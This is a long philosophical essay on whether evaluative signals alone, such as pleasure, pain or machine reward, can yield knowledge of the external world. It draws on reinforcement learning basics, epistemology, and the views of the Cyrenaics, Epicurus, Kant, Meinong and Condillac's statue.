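# Whether evaluative feedback alone can give an agent knowledge of the external world

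## What the question asks

Pleasure and pain are evaluative signals, through which an animal registers that things are going well or badly for it. Engineers give learning machines numerical rewards that do a similar job. These signals shape what animals and machines learn to do. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether such signals alone could also give an agent knowledge of the external world, meaning whatever exists independently of the agent's mind. Research on machines that learn from reward has made parts of this dispute precise enough to calculate with.

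An imaginary creature, something like a mussel, clings to a rock and can only open or close its shell. It has no sight, hearing, smell, taste or touch, and it cannot feel the position of its shell. It has less to go on than the statue imagined by the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac, which gains its senses one by one, starting with smell. After each movement the creature feels somewhat better or somewhat worse, and nothing else ever reaches it. An observer on the shore can see that the feelings vary because opening brings food when the tide is in and dries the flesh when it is out. The creature has a good memory and can tell which movement it has just made. What could it come to know? Presumably it could learn that opening has felt better than closing lately, and perhaps that something makes the difference. It would have more trouble learning that this something comes and goes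 about twice a day, and there seems to be no way for it to learn that the something is wet.

### Evaluation and instruction

An evaluative signal indicates how good or bad things are for the agent without describing what they are. Instructive feedback gives the right answer or action, which is the same whatever the agent did. In *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, Gureckis gives the example of a child who calls a bird a dog. A parent who replies "No, that's a bird" is giving instructive feedback. A school grade is evaluative because it rises when the pupil does well, but nobody could work out the answer to an exam question from it.

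Purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action the agent took. It doesn't indicate whether another action would have gone better, whereas an instructor would name the best action after the first wrong choice. If the mussel opens and feels fairly good, it has learned something about opening but nothing about closing. To compare them it has to try both, probably many times. In simulations of 2,000 problems, each with ten possible actions whose rewards vary randomly around their own averages, a learner that always repeats the action with the best results so far finds the truly best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, the best action happened to give low rewards at first, and the learner never went back to it.

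Evaluative feedback can sometimes work as instruction. If the mussel already knew that exactly one of its two movements was right at any moment, a bad feeling after opening would be as good as an instruction to close. But then part of the information comes from what the mussel knew beforehand.

Unlike instruction, evaluation also does not need a source that has the right answer. A designer can reward a robot according to its battery reading, as Gureckis notes, without knowing what the robot should do in a given room. So if an agent does learn about its surroundings from evaluative signals, it need not be copying someone else's knowledge.

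Pleasure, pain and machine reward share this role and may share nothing else. A reward in a computer program is a number, and its definition does not require anyone to feel it. This makes no difference to arguments about how much information a signal carries, because a signal carries the same amount of information about the tide whether or not it hurts. Other arguments depend on what a feeling reveals to the one who has it, and we cannot assume that these apply to machines just because they apply to animals.

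Ordinary pain is also more than an evaluative signal. A burn hurts in the hand, and it stings or throbs. Only its unpleasantness, which philosophers call its valence, is strictly evaluative. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, discusses a related puzzle that Juechems and Summerfield named the paradox of reward. A video game awards points, but nobody awards points to an animal, and animals do not obviously have a channel for rewards separate from their senses. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensory observations, and the animal itself has to assign them a value. If that is right, no real animal is in the mussel's position. The mussel case removes everything from pleasure except its pleasantness, and it is unclear how much of a feeling would be left.

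### Three readings of "alone"

The word "alone" can mean at least three things here, and much apparent disagreement comes from running them together.

The mussel is a case of evaluation as *sole input*: the agent receives evaluative signals and nothing else.

Evaluation is the *sole teacher* when the agent has other senses but only evaluation changes what it learns. Gureckis mentions a program that learned to play classic Atari video games at close to human level from raw screen pixels. The pixels showed where the ball and the paddle were, and the rewards determined what the program learned to do with that information.

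Evaluation is the *sole ground* when it alone justifies what the agent believes, however the agent came by the belief. For example, a patient wakes from an anaesthetic and sees a hospital room, but she suspects that she is hallucinating and gives no weight to what she sees. The pain of her wound persuades her that the bed and the room are real. She may be reasoning badly, and she has plenty of other input, but her question is about what pain can justify.

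An answer to one reading of the question need not settle the others. If the game program's screen were blanked and the rewards continued, the program would be in the mussel's position. Its success therefore shows that evaluation can teach an agent that sees, but not what evaluation could do for an agent that doesn't. Feedback that teaches an agent to form a belief also doesn't necessarily justify that belief. When the trained program judges that the ball is on the left of the screen, the current pixels support that judgment, and the rewards it collected last week do not. Conversely, the patient learned what beds and rooms are by looking and touching, so pain might conceivably justify a belief that pain could never have given her. If the mussel could come to know about the tide, however, that would show that evaluation can teach it, since the mussel had nothing else to learn from.

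On any of these readings, "alone" limits what the agent receives but not what it starts with. The mussel started with a memory and a record of its own movements. Evolution might also have given it expectations. A mussel that hatched disposed to assume that two conditions alternate about every six hours would need to learn far less from its feelings than one that assumed nothing. Anyone who claims that evaluation suffices for knowledge should therefore list what the agent started with, since in practice this often accounts for much of what the agent comes to know.

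### Four things an agent might know

"Knowledge of the external world" also covers several kinds of knowledge. An agent might know that something exists outside its mind, what that thing is like, what is good or bad for itself, or what to do.

Everyday examples show that these are different. A sleeper who is shoved in the dark knows that something is there but may not know what it is. A person with toothache knows that something is bad but may not know what to do about it. Someone who enjoys a third helping of food can feel better without being better off.

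Evaluation looks most promising for the practical items, but even there we can easily credit the agent with too much. To think "this is bad for me", an agent must already pick out some thing to judge. A creature that can think only "bad, now" is thinking about its own condition and not yet about an object.

A further difficulty is that knowing what to do may not be knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) describes Gilbert Ryle's argument that knowing how to do something differs from knowing any set of facts, since a person could know many facts about swimming and still not know how to swim. Carl Ginet replied that knowing how to do a thing is knowing that a certain act is a way to do it. If the mussel becomes very good at opening and closing at the right times, then on Ryle's view it may have a skill and no knowledge of facts. On Ginet's view it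 knows a fact, but that fact might only be that opening is a way to feel better, which is not a fact about the tide. On either view, the mussel's good behavior isn't enough to show that it knows anything about the external world.

### Justification, reliability and scepticism

To know a fact, an agent has to believe it, and the belief has to be true. The first condition alone is hard for the mussel to meet. It cannot know that something exists outside it unless it can think that something does, and whether feelings could give it that thought is a separate problem.

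True belief is still not enough for knowledge, because a belief can be true by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Hal, a hypochondriac who can't help being convinced that he has a fatal illness, though no doctor has told him so. He happens to be right, but he doesn't know that he is ill. A mussel wouldn't know either if it came to believe that something happens twice a day only because its digestion happened to follow the same rhythm.

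Philosophers call the missing ingredient justification, and they disagree about what it is. *Evidentialists* hold that a belief is justified when the believer has evidence for it, which on many versions means experiences that present the belief as true. *Reliabilists* hold that justification depends on how the belief was formed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the standard version to Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process behind it yields mostly true beliefs. The process can sometimes produce false beliefs, but well over half must be true. David Armstrong had earlier compared such beliefs to the readings of a good thermometer, which are useful even though the thermometer has no reasons for them.

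On either account, a belief can be justified without being knowledge. Someone whose birth certificate, medical records and family all give the same wrong birthday has a justified false belief. Even a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge, as Edmund Gettier showed in 1963. In a well-known case, Henry drives through a district full of fake barn fronts, which look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is good and his belief is true, but most philosophers deny that he knows, since any of the neighbouring fronts would have fooled him.

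The choice between evidence and reliability matters a great deal for evaluative signals. Suppose that whenever the mussel feels a certain kind of bad, it believes that the water has gone, and that it is right nine times in ten. (This assumes, generously, that it can think about water.) A reliabilist can count the belief as justified. But the mussel resembles Norman, a clairvoyant whom Laurence BonJour invented in 1980 as an objection to reliabilism. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no reason to think that he has it when it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour's intuition, which many share, is that this belief is unjustified. In the opposite case, a demon feeds everyone false perceptions indistinguishable from ours. These perceptions are unreliable, yet the victims' beliefs seem as reasonable as our own.

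The division between *internalists* and *externalists* underlies these cases. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is inside the subject's mind, or on what the subject can recognise by reflection. Externalists deny this. In *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, Vahid (2017) credits externalists with a plausible account of why justified beliefs tend to be true, but thinks they neglect the subject's own perspective and so miss the force of scepticism. Vahid adds that both camps have made large concessions, and that some philosophers now accept more than one kind of justification.

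The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines scepticism in its most general form as the view that people do not or cannot know anything at all. Scepticism about the external world is narrower. The usual argument for it starts from a case like that of a brain in a vat of nutrients. A machine stimulates the brain so that it has exactly the experiences you have had. The brain believes what you believe, but most of its beliefs are false. You cannot tell from your experience that you are not such a brain. The sceptic concludes that you do not know that the things around you exist.

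The brain in the vat would have all your pains and pleasures as well, so the argument seems to apply to evaluative signals just as it does to sight. This suggests that if an objection to the mussel's knowledge would count equally against a sighted person's, it is general scepticism and has no special bearing on evaluation. The objections specific to evaluation are those that sight or touch could meet but a feeling of better or worse could not.

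### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how agents can learn to act from rewards. It is relevant here because it defines exactly what the agent receives and what the agent does with it. Since the 1990s, as Haas recounts, researchers have also found that one of the field's learning rules closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons in mammalian brains.

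Researchers picture learning as a step-by-step exchange between an agent and its environment. At each step the environment is in some *state*, which is everything about the present that affects what happens next. The agent receives an *observation*, which may reveal all of the state or only part of it, and chooses an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the aim of learning is to find a policy that maximizes the long-run sum of rewards. A *hidden state* is a fact about the environment that affects what happens but that the agent does not observe directly. Some agents also build a *world model*, an internal representation that they, or someone inspecting them, can use to predict what their actions would lead to, but many do well without one.

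"Environment" has a broader meaning in this vocabulary than in ordinary speech. It covers whatever the agent cannot change at will, which usually includes the agent's own body. An animal's muscles and sense organs, a robot's motors, and even the machinery that computes the reward all count. If a mussel discovered that something beyond its control caused its feelings, that thing might be only its own stomach. The stomach exists independently of the mussel's mind, but it is not what most people hope to reach when they ask about the external world.

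The tide shows how a hidden state works. Suppose that with the tide in, opening brings a reward of 0.9 and closing 0.8, and with the tide out, opening brings 0.1 and closing 0.2. Let the tide be in half the time and, unlike a real tide, change at random from step to step. A mussel that could observe the tide would open when it was in and close when it was out, for an average of 0.55. Our mussel cannot, and its two movements average exactly 0.5 each, so a simple record of averages would give it no reason to prefer either. (Real tides last for hours, so that recent feelings would hold some clue to the present one.)

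A learner of the simplest kind keeps an estimate for each action and corrects it after each reward:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

Say the mussel's estimate for opening is 0.5 and its step size, which controls how fast it learns, is 0.1. It opens with the tide in and receives 0.9. The new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.54. If it next opens with the tide out and receives 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.496. The tide causes both changes, but no term in the calculation stands for the tide.

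In most problems, unlike this one, actions also lead to new situations. The learner then needs a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward it can expect from a situation. Haas explains the difference between reward and value with coffee. Drinking it is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has value because it leads to the drinking. To learn this, the agent adds the reward it has just received to its estimate for the new situation, and moves its estimate for the previous situation towards the sum. Suppose it values standing at the grinder at 0.2 and having ground coffee at 0.8. It grinds and receives no reward. With the same step size, and no discount for delay, the value of standing at the grinder rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.26. The value rose because grinding yields ground coffee, but nobody could recover that fact from the number 0.26.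 One point in dispute is whether an agent whose estimates respond to such facts thereby knows them.

### Five answers

Philosophers and researchers have given five main answers to the question. The Cyrenaics, a Greek school that made pleasure the goal of life, held that people know their own feelings but cannot know what causes them. Condillac, in the eighteenth century, thought that pleasure and pain drive all learning, but that learners discover that something exists outside them only through touch, when solid bodies resist them. John Locke, some decades earlier, argued that pleasure and pain make people as certain of things outside them as they need to be to conduct their lives. Some philosophers today hold that pain and pleasure represent harm and benefit, so feeling them already gives a person information, true or false, about their body or surroundings. Some researchers who study learning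 from reward maintain that an agent that pursues reward well enough, in a rich enough environment, will acquire whatever knowledge the pursuit requires.

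## The view that feelings reveal only the person who has them

The Cyrenaics were named after Cyrene, a Greek city in North Africa where their founder, Aristippus, was born in about 435 BC. He was a companion of Socrates and talked a great deal about pleasure. His grandson, also named Aristippus, worked out the school's theory of knowledge. None of the Cyrenaics' own writings on it survive, so the evidence comes from later authors, many of them opponents. Tsouna's *Sources and Testimonies* (2024) collects these reports in translation. The fullest report is by Sextus Empiricus, a physician and sceptic who probably lived in the second century AD.

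The theory concerns *pathē*, or affections, the Greek term for whatever a person undergoes and is aware of undergoing. As Sextus reports it, people can grasp their own affections and cannot be wrong about them, but they cannot grasp what produces them. Someone who eats honey can be certain that she is being sweetened, but not that the honey is sweet.

### "I am sweetened"

The Cyrenaics coined the odd verb in "I am sweetened" to describe only how something is affecting the speaker. "The honey is sweet" attributes a quality to the honey that it may not have, and even "the honey tastes sweet to me" mentions the honey. They also used adverbs for this purpose, so that a person could be "moved yellowly" by something that was not yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Cyrenaics* compares these expressions with a twentieth-century theory on which a person who sees yellow is sensing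 in a yellow way, rather than inspecting a yellow object in her mind. If the comparison is right, the Cyrenaics did not have to explain what such private objects would be.

An early critic, the Epicurean Colotes, joked that people who talked like this would have to call themselves "walled" and "horsed" whenever they saw a wall or a horse. Plutarch, in *Adversus Coloten*, calls the joke malicious, though he concedes that such things follow from what the Cyrenaics taught. The Cyrenaics seem to have used the new verbs only for qualities such as sweetness, cold and whiteness. They went on talking about honey, wine and hail as things that exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that they never seriously doubted that a world exists outside the mind, although some scholars read them as more radical. Sextus has them say only that the external cause "perhaps exists".

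Affections therefore include much more than pleasure and pain. The ancient reports disagree about how the others fit in. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated in 1925), lists just two states, pleasure as a smooth motion and pain as a rough one. Aristocles adds a third, comparing pain to a storm at sea, pleasure to gentle waves and the third state to a calm. Seeing white or tasting something sweet would normally belong to the third state. Sextus adds that the Cyrenaics used pleasure to decide what to approve of and the other affections as evidence.

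The theory covers colours and tastes as well as evaluative signals. According to the theory, a person can be certain of experiencing a pain or a patch of yellow, but she cannot tell from either experience what caused it. To that extent, the theory is a form of general scepticism.

### Jaundice, honey and fire

Some of the Cyrenaics' examples show that different causes can produce the same affection. People in antiquity believed that jaundice makes everything look yellow, so a patient could be "yellowed" by a white wall. Someone who presses on an eye sees two of whatever is in front of her. Being yellowed is the same affection whether or not the wall is yellow, so it cannot establish the wall's colour.

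In other examples, one cause has different effects. Some people dislike honey, and some animals happily eat olive shoots that people find bitter. An anonymous commentator on Plato's *Theaetetus* records that the Cyrenaics made a bolder argument about fire. I grasp that I am being burnt, they argued, but it isn't evident that fire is such as to burn, because if it were, it would burn everything.

The fire argument is weak because it shows only that fire does not burn everything it touches. Fire may still have the power to burn flesh but not stone, and both would be facts about fire.

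The jaundice argument is better, but it considers an affection in isolation. In ordinary life the patient would ask a friend what colour the wall was. The Cyrenaics replied that the two share the word "white" but cannot feel each other's affections, so they cannot tell whether the word stands for the same thing in both of them. But the patient only wants to know whether her eyes distinguish walls as they did last month. If her friend can still tell apart walls that now look the same to her, she has learned something about her eyes, whatever white is like for either of them.

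Aristocles, a follower of Aristotle, objected that even "I am being burnt" claims more than the Cyrenaics allowed, because it is a statement and not an affection. Anyone who knows that it is true knows that there is an affection, someone who undergoes it and something that produces it. She also knows that it is happening to her and not to her neighbour, and now rather than last year. Aristocles is right that the statement contains all this, but she can know that something is burning her without knowing what it is. By his own account, the Cyrenaics said that people who are burnt or cut know that they are undergoing something, but cannot tell whether fire or iron is doing it. His objection establishes only that the affection has a cause, which the Cyrenaics seem to have assumed all along.

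### Epicurus on what pleasure comes from

Epicurus, who founded his school in Athens in the late fourth century BC, also held that pleasure is the goal of life, but he drew the opposite conclusion about what feelings reveal. Cicero reports that Epicurus placed the standard of judgment in the senses, people's general notions of things, and pleasure. Sextus gives the argument in a passage included in *Epicurea*, Epicurus.info's collection of translated fragments.

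Epicurus defended the senses by comparing them to pleasure and pain. He expected his readers to find it obvious that pleasure comes from something pleasant. What produces pleasure can never fail to be pleasant, he argued, and what produces pain must be painful in its nature. In the same way, whatever produces a visual appearance must be as it appears, and likewise for hearing and the other senses. He concluded that all appearances are true and that mistakes arise only when people add opinions to them.

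Whether it is obvious that whatever pleases someone is pleasant depends on what "pleasant" means. If a pleasant thing is one with the power to please, the premise is obvious, since anything that pleases someone has just exercised that power. But she learns very little about the thing this way, just as the medical student in a Molière comedy explains nothing when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. If a pleasant thing is instead one that is pleasant in its own nature, whoever meets it, the premise is a substantial claim and is no longer obvious.

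Plutarch tells of a Spartan lady who visited Beronice, the wife of King Deiotarus. As soon as they came close, each turned away, one sickened by perfume and the other by butter. If "pleasant" means only "able to please", there is no puzzle, because the perfume could please one woman and disgust the other. But if the perfume is pleasant or unpleasant by nature, it seems that it must be both.

Plutarch also records the Epicureans' reply that most things are mixtures, and that the passages in different people's sense organs admit different ingredients. Each woman is therefore right about the part of the perfume that reaches her. This removes the contradiction, but each woman can say only that her part suits her nose or doesn't, so she still knows only its power to affect her.

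Hegesias, who led a later branch of the Cyrenaics, raised a harder case. According to Diogenes Laertius, he denied that anything is naturally pleasant or unpleasant, and he attributed the fact that the same things please some people and pain others to lack, rarity or surfeit. For example, water stops delighting a thirsty walker after her third cup. The Epicureans can reply that the passages in her mouth have changed. But that change is in the walker, so her pleasure depends on both the water and her thirst, and she could not tell from the pleasure alone how much each contributed.

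So the argument establishes that something acted on her that could please her in the state she was in. Most people might not count that thing as real. A text in Long and Sedley's *The Hellenistic Philosophers* defends the visions of dreamers and madmen as true, because they move people and what doesn't exist moves nothing. By that standard, an imaginary feast would count as a pleasant thing that acted on her.

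For deciding what to do, though, a thing's power to please may be all that matters. A diner choosing between honey and olives needs to know which she will enjoy, not what they are made of. There was some precedent for limiting feelings to guiding choices. Sedley's *Sextus Empiricus and the Atomist Criteria of Truth* discusses a report by Diotimus that Democritus, from whom Epicurus took much of his physics, had three separate standards: appearances for things that are not evident, concepts for inquiry, and feelings for choice and avoidance. If Epicurus had kept to that division, his claim about pleasure would have been easier to defend, but it could not have supported his claim about eyesight.

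Plutarch thought that the Epicureans were in the same position as the Cyrenaics, whom they mocked. A square tower looks round from far away. Epicurus explained that a thin film of atoms travels from the tower to the eye and loses its corners on the way, so the eye correctly registers a round film. Plutarch replied that the appearance is then true of the film and not of the tower, which is hardly different from saying that one is sweetened. The Epicureans answered that an observer can walk up to the tower, just as she can wait for a distant figure to come closer and see whether it is Plato. Plutarch asked why the nearer view should count for more if all appearances are equally true. That is a fair question, but the observer at least has a nearer view of the tower, and it is hard to say what a closer look at a pleasure would be.

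### Kant's green meadow

In section VII of the Introduction to the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant argues that colour can contribute to knowledge of an object but pleasure cannot. He was explaining how judging that something is beautiful differs from judging what it is like. On his theory, space comes from the mind, yet it helps people to know things as they appear. Sensations such as colour also belong to the subject, but they contribute to knowledge because through them something real is given. The pleasure or displeasure that goes with a representation of a thing is the only subjective element that cannot become part of knowledge. Kant writes that a person knows nothing about the object through it, although the pleasure may well be the effect of knowing something.

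In section 3 of the "Analytic of the Beautiful", reprinted in Lander University's *The Reading Selection from "Analytic of the Beautiful"*, Kant distinguishes two kinds of sensation. The green of a meadow belongs to objective sensation, because seeing it is perceiving an object, while the meadow's agreeableness belongs to subjective sensation, which represents no object. He reserves the word "feeling" for the second kind. He holds that feeling refers only to the subject and contributes nothing to knowledge, not even to the subject's knowledge of itself.

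Kant's claim that pleasure doesn't describe anything, even the person who has it, is stricter than anything in the Cyrenaics. They thought that being pleased was among the few things a person could know for certain. Kant can accept that people know when they are pleased, because his claim is only about what the pleasure itself describes. Unlike the Cyrenaics, he allows that sensations of colour can represent objects.

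Kant's contrast rests partly on a definition, because in section 3 he uses "feeling" as his name for whatever must remain purely subjective. A critic can accept the name and still ask whether it applies to pleasure. An example gives Kant some support. Suppose that two walkers see the same meadow, and one enjoys it while the other, who has hay fever, hates it. They can still agree about its colour, its size and every flower in it. If the first walker's enjoyment faded while she looked, the meadow would not seem to lose any of these features, as it would if the green faded.

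The example depends on both walkers being able to see the meadow, so the question is only whether pleasure adds anything to what they perceive. The mussel's only input is evaluative, so it perceives no object that its pleasure could be about. Kant's view implies that such a creature would not perceive its surroundings at all, even dimly or partially.

### Meinong's reply

Alexius Meinong, an Austrian philosopher and psychologist, came to reject this account of feeling. In 1894 he still thought that a thing's value consists in its capacity to be valued, which makes value depend on people's feelings. According to Simons (2017), in *Objects and Objectives, Dignitatives and Desideratives*, he gradually came to see values as objective. His mature theory, in *On Emotional Presentation* (first published in German in 1917), is that people become acquainted with values through their emotions, but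 that the values do not depend on those emotions or on anyone's attitude.

To "present" something, in Meinong's sense, is to bring it before the mind. A visual experience presents the blue of the sky, and a person who calls the sky blue is talking about the sky, not her eyes. Meinong thought that feelings can present things in the same way. When she calls the sky beautiful, her delight presents a feature of the sky, and she is talking about the sky rather than her delight.

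Ordinary speech gives him some support. People distinguish between how good something is and how much they are enjoying it. A diner with a cold may say that the soup is probably excellent but she can't enjoy it today. If agreeableness referred only to the subject, it would be odd for her to make allowances for her cold, as the patient with jaundice does for her eyes. But Kant could answer that she is predicting what she would enjoy if she were well. That is a fact about the soup's power to please, so the example does not decide between them.

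Whiting, in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, attacks the comparison with perception directly. We always perceive things in a particular manner, such as by seeing or hearing them. Whiting asks in what manner we could perceive value through emotion. None of the five senses will do, and he argues that feeling, the usual candidate, won't do either. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks that emotions literally are perceptions. Meinong might escape it by claiming only that feeling and sight both bring features before the mind, whatever the manner. He would then have to explain how feeling does this, and could no longer rely on the analogy with colour to do so.

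Suppose that he is right anyway. His theory would still not help the mussel much. Meinong described the feelings involved in valuing as pleasure or displeasure at the existence or non-existence of something. To be glad that the sky is clear, a person must already have the sky in mind, and sight or thought has to put it there. Feeling would then give her knowledge of the value of things that she knows about in some other way. (Present-day theories on which pain represents bodily harm are less demanding, because they do not require the sufferer to have an object in mind beforehand.)

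### The argument in steps

The Cyrenaics and Kant had different purposes, but their reasoning about pleasure and pain fits a common pattern:

1. In feeling pleasure or pain, a person is aware only of how she is affected. *Meinong rejects this step, because he thinks that she can also be aware of a value.*
2. Different causes can produce the same feeling, and the same cause can produce different feelings. *Epicurus rejects this step. He holds that whatever pleases is pleasant in its nature, and that people who react differently to a mixture are in contact with different parts of it.*
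3. So a feeling does not show what its cause is like.
4. Feelings can give knowledge of an external thing only if a feeling shows what that thing is like.
5. So feelings cannot give knowledge of external things.

The Cyrenaics would apply this argument to every affection, Kant only to pleasure and displeasure. Kant wouldn't need step 2, because a feeling that represents nothing doesn't show what its cause is like, even if it always has the same cause.

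Steps 1 to 3 are plausible for the bare pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling, but step 4 is much less so. If a sailor's knee has ached before every storm for twenty years, she has good reason to expect a storm when it aches again, even though the ache is nothing like a storm. Kant's own remark that pleasure may be the effect of knowing something allows for this, because an effect can be evidence of its cause without representing it. The Epicureans stated the principle openly. In the text that Long and Sedley translate, seeing and hearing are facts just as being in pain is, and people should infer what is not evident from what is. Epicurus argued in this way that empty space exists, because things evidently move and could not do so without it.

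The sailor, however, learned what her aches meant by watching storms. An ache may be the only ground for her belief on a particular morning, but it was never her only input. An agent whose only input is evaluative signals can compare them only with one another and with its own actions. The signals may still form a pattern. If opening the shell feels good many times in a row, then bad many times, then good again, the mussel has evidence, which no single feeling provides, that something other than its own choice of movement is making the difference and that this something changes slowly.

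A strict Cyrenaic could object that the pattern lies in the past. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, each affection is evidence only of itself and only while it lasts, so no one can now grasp yesterday's feelings. This blocks the inference, but it also rules out too much. Aristocles pointed out that doctors and sailors infer from signs what will happen, and that dogs find the tracks of wild animals. They all rely on memory. If the mussel knows nothing because its memory could be wrong, then doctors, sailors and dogs know nothing either.

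A more specific difficulty is how the mussel would come to think of a "something" that makes the difference. The Cyrenaics spoke freely of "that which is burning me", and Epicurus of pleasant things, but they had handled fire and honey since childhood. Neither explained how a creature that had only ever felt better or worse could come to think of a cause outside itself.

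## The view that feeling drives learning but touch or resistance reveals objects

In his *Traité des sensations* (*Treatise on Sensations*, 1754), Condillac tried to explain how a creature that begins with only sensations could come to think of things outside itself. He later revised the book, and the 1798 text, which a French publisher reprinted in 1984, includes his changes. He wrote that his friend Mademoiselle Ferrand, who died before he finished the book, had contributed more to it than he had.

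Condillac's statue has the inner organs of a human being, a mind with no ideas, and a marble surface that blocks each sense until an experimenter opens it. The experimenter opens smell first because Condillac thinks it contributes least to human knowledge.

### The smell of a rose

Condillac imagines a statue with a rose held to its nose. An onlooker sees a statue smelling a rose, but the statue has no notion of a rose, a nose or a body. It has only a scent and nothing to contrast it with, so from its own point of view, Condillac says, it is the smell of a rose. When it later smells a carnation or a violet, it will be that smell instead.

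The first smell takes up the statue's whole capacity to feel, and Condillac calls this attention. He thinks no sensation is neutral in itself, so the statue is already enjoying itself or suffering. But it cannot yet want anything. Even if the smell were violently painful, the statue could not wish it to stop, because it would not know it could be in any other state. People in pain want relief because they remember being without the pain.

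Memory makes desire possible. When a carnation replaces the rose, a trace of the rose's smell remains, and the statue attends to both smells. In doing so it compares them, and when it notices that they differ, it makes a judgment. If the statue is worse off now than it remembers being, it feels a need to become what it was. Its faculties turn towards the remembered smell, and Condillac calls this desire. Pleasure also guides memory, since the statue dwells on the smells that would make it happiest and passes quickly over the rest.

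He concludes that pleasure and pain are the sole principle of the statue's mental development. In part IV of the book, where the statue has all five senses, he imagines nature satisfying all the statue's needs before it can feel them. Such a creature, he thinks, would receive images as a mirror does and keep none of them. In his account of how the statue learns about apples, they all seem alike at first. Then the statue finds that some taste better than others, and its desire for pleasure and fear of disgust lead it to compare them by sight, smell and touch until it can sort them into kinds. It learns nothing about things that neither please nor hurt it.

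On this account, evaluation drives all of the statue's learning, but it isn't the statue's only input. The shapes and colours of the apples reach the statue through its senses, and pleasure determines which of them it notices. The claim that evaluation drives all learning may be too strong. Condillac argues that when a sudden change of smell surprises the statue, the surprise stimulates its mind only by sharpening the contrast between pleasure and pain. But it isn't obvious that the statue would overlook a change between two equally pleasant smells.

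With smell alone, the statue can count to about three and form general ideas of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. If jonquil, rose and violet have always come in that order, it expects the violet when it smells the rose. All this knowledge concerns its own states. It cannot tell that its memories have a cause inside it while its present smells have a cause outside it. Hearing and taste would give it more states, but it still would not suspect that they came from anywhere else.

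Condillac argues that even sight would not make the statue notice shapes. Colours spread out and have edges, but the statue would have no need that could lead it to trace those edges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac* objects that he assumes, apparently without realising it, that the statue enjoys colours but not shapes. If it liked triangles, by his own principle it would learn to look for them, though it would still take them for states of itself.

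Disappointment does not teach Condillac's statue that anything exists besides itself. When it wants to be the smell of a rose again, it may become the smell of a violet instead. But some of its wishes have come true before, and it knows nothing of obstacles, so it supposes that whatever it desires is within its power. Even if an experimenter held the same flower under its nose forever, and its expectation of a change was never met, it would not suspect that the experimenter existed.

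Repeated failure may be evidence of outside interference, but the statue could not form that hypothesis, because all its ideas, such as "rose", "better" or "before", are ideas of its own states.

The statue can tell a rose from a violet even when it likes them equally, which the mussel can't do. But unlike the mussel, the statue can't act, so it can only try to distract itself by imagining a nicer smell.

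### Two sensations of solidity, or one

Touch is not enough by itself either. If the statue could feel but stayed motionless in still air, it would be warm or cold and comfortable or in pain, and it would take these feelings, too, for states of itself. A pain in the arm would not show it that it had an arm. Condillac observes that he judges a pain to extend along his arm only because he already knows, from using the arm, that it is long. He can tell whether the pain reaches his wrist, but not whether it fills a quarter or half of the arm's thickness. If he is right, people learn even the location of a pain with the help of movement and touch.

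So the statue has to move. Pain contracts its muscles and its limbs jerk about, although it doesn't intend to move or know that it is moving. Some of these movements happen to relieve a pain or bring a pleasure, which gives the statue an interest in them. Sooner or later its hand lands on its chest. In the revised text, the argument then runs as follows:

1. The hand presses on the chest, and the statue has a sensation of solidity. Two solid bodies cannot occupy the same place. Condillac holds that this sensation, by its nature, represents two things that keep each other out, so the statue cannot take it for a state in which it finds only itself.
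2. The statue feels the contact in its hand and also in its chest. The two sensations answer each other, and it recognises itself on both sides.
3. It slides its hand along its arm and over its chest and head without lifting it. The unbroken series of double sensations joins these parts into a single body. If the hand had jumped from place to place, each part would have seemed a separate body.
4. The hand meets something else, such as a table. The statue again feels two things keeping each other out, but now it feels the contact only in its hand. No answer comes from the other side, and it judges that the other thing is not itself.

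Condillac imagines that the statue is astonished not to find itself in everything it touches and stretches out its arms as if to look for itself.

The statue then learns through touch to attribute its other sensations to objects. In the first edition, Condillac restores the sense of smell to the statue, which can already touch, and leads it into a flower bed, where it again takes itself for the smells. By chance it picks up a flower and moves it towards its face and away again, and the scent grows and fades. The statue repeats the movement deliberately and begins to suspect that the scent comes from the flower. After enough practice, it seems to smell the scent in the flower itself.

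The scent changes with what the statue does, much as the mussel's feelings change with what it does. But unlike the mussel, the statue is already holding something that it can trace the change to.

### What the missing answer justifies

The missing second sensation of solidity matters less to the argument than it seems to. The smelling statue never has this sensation, and it learns nothing from the lack. The touching statue learns from its absence only because it has already perceived two things through solidity and has come to expect a second sensation when it touches its own body. Most of the argument therefore depends on step 1. Step 4 settles only whether the second thing is part of the statue.

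Even for that purpose, the test can go wrong in both directions. A woman who has slept on her arm may wake in the dark, touch it with her other hand and feel the contact only in that hand, so the test would class her own arm as an external object. And if an experimenter pressed on the statue's chest whenever its hand met a table, the statue would get two matching sensations and might take the table for part of itself. Neither case would trouble a reliabilist much, because numb limbs and such experimenters are rare enough that the test produces mostly true beliefs. An evidentialist could also accept the statue's belief, provided that solidity really does present a second thing. The general sceptic would reject both defences, since a brain in a vat could have the same pattern of double and single touches.

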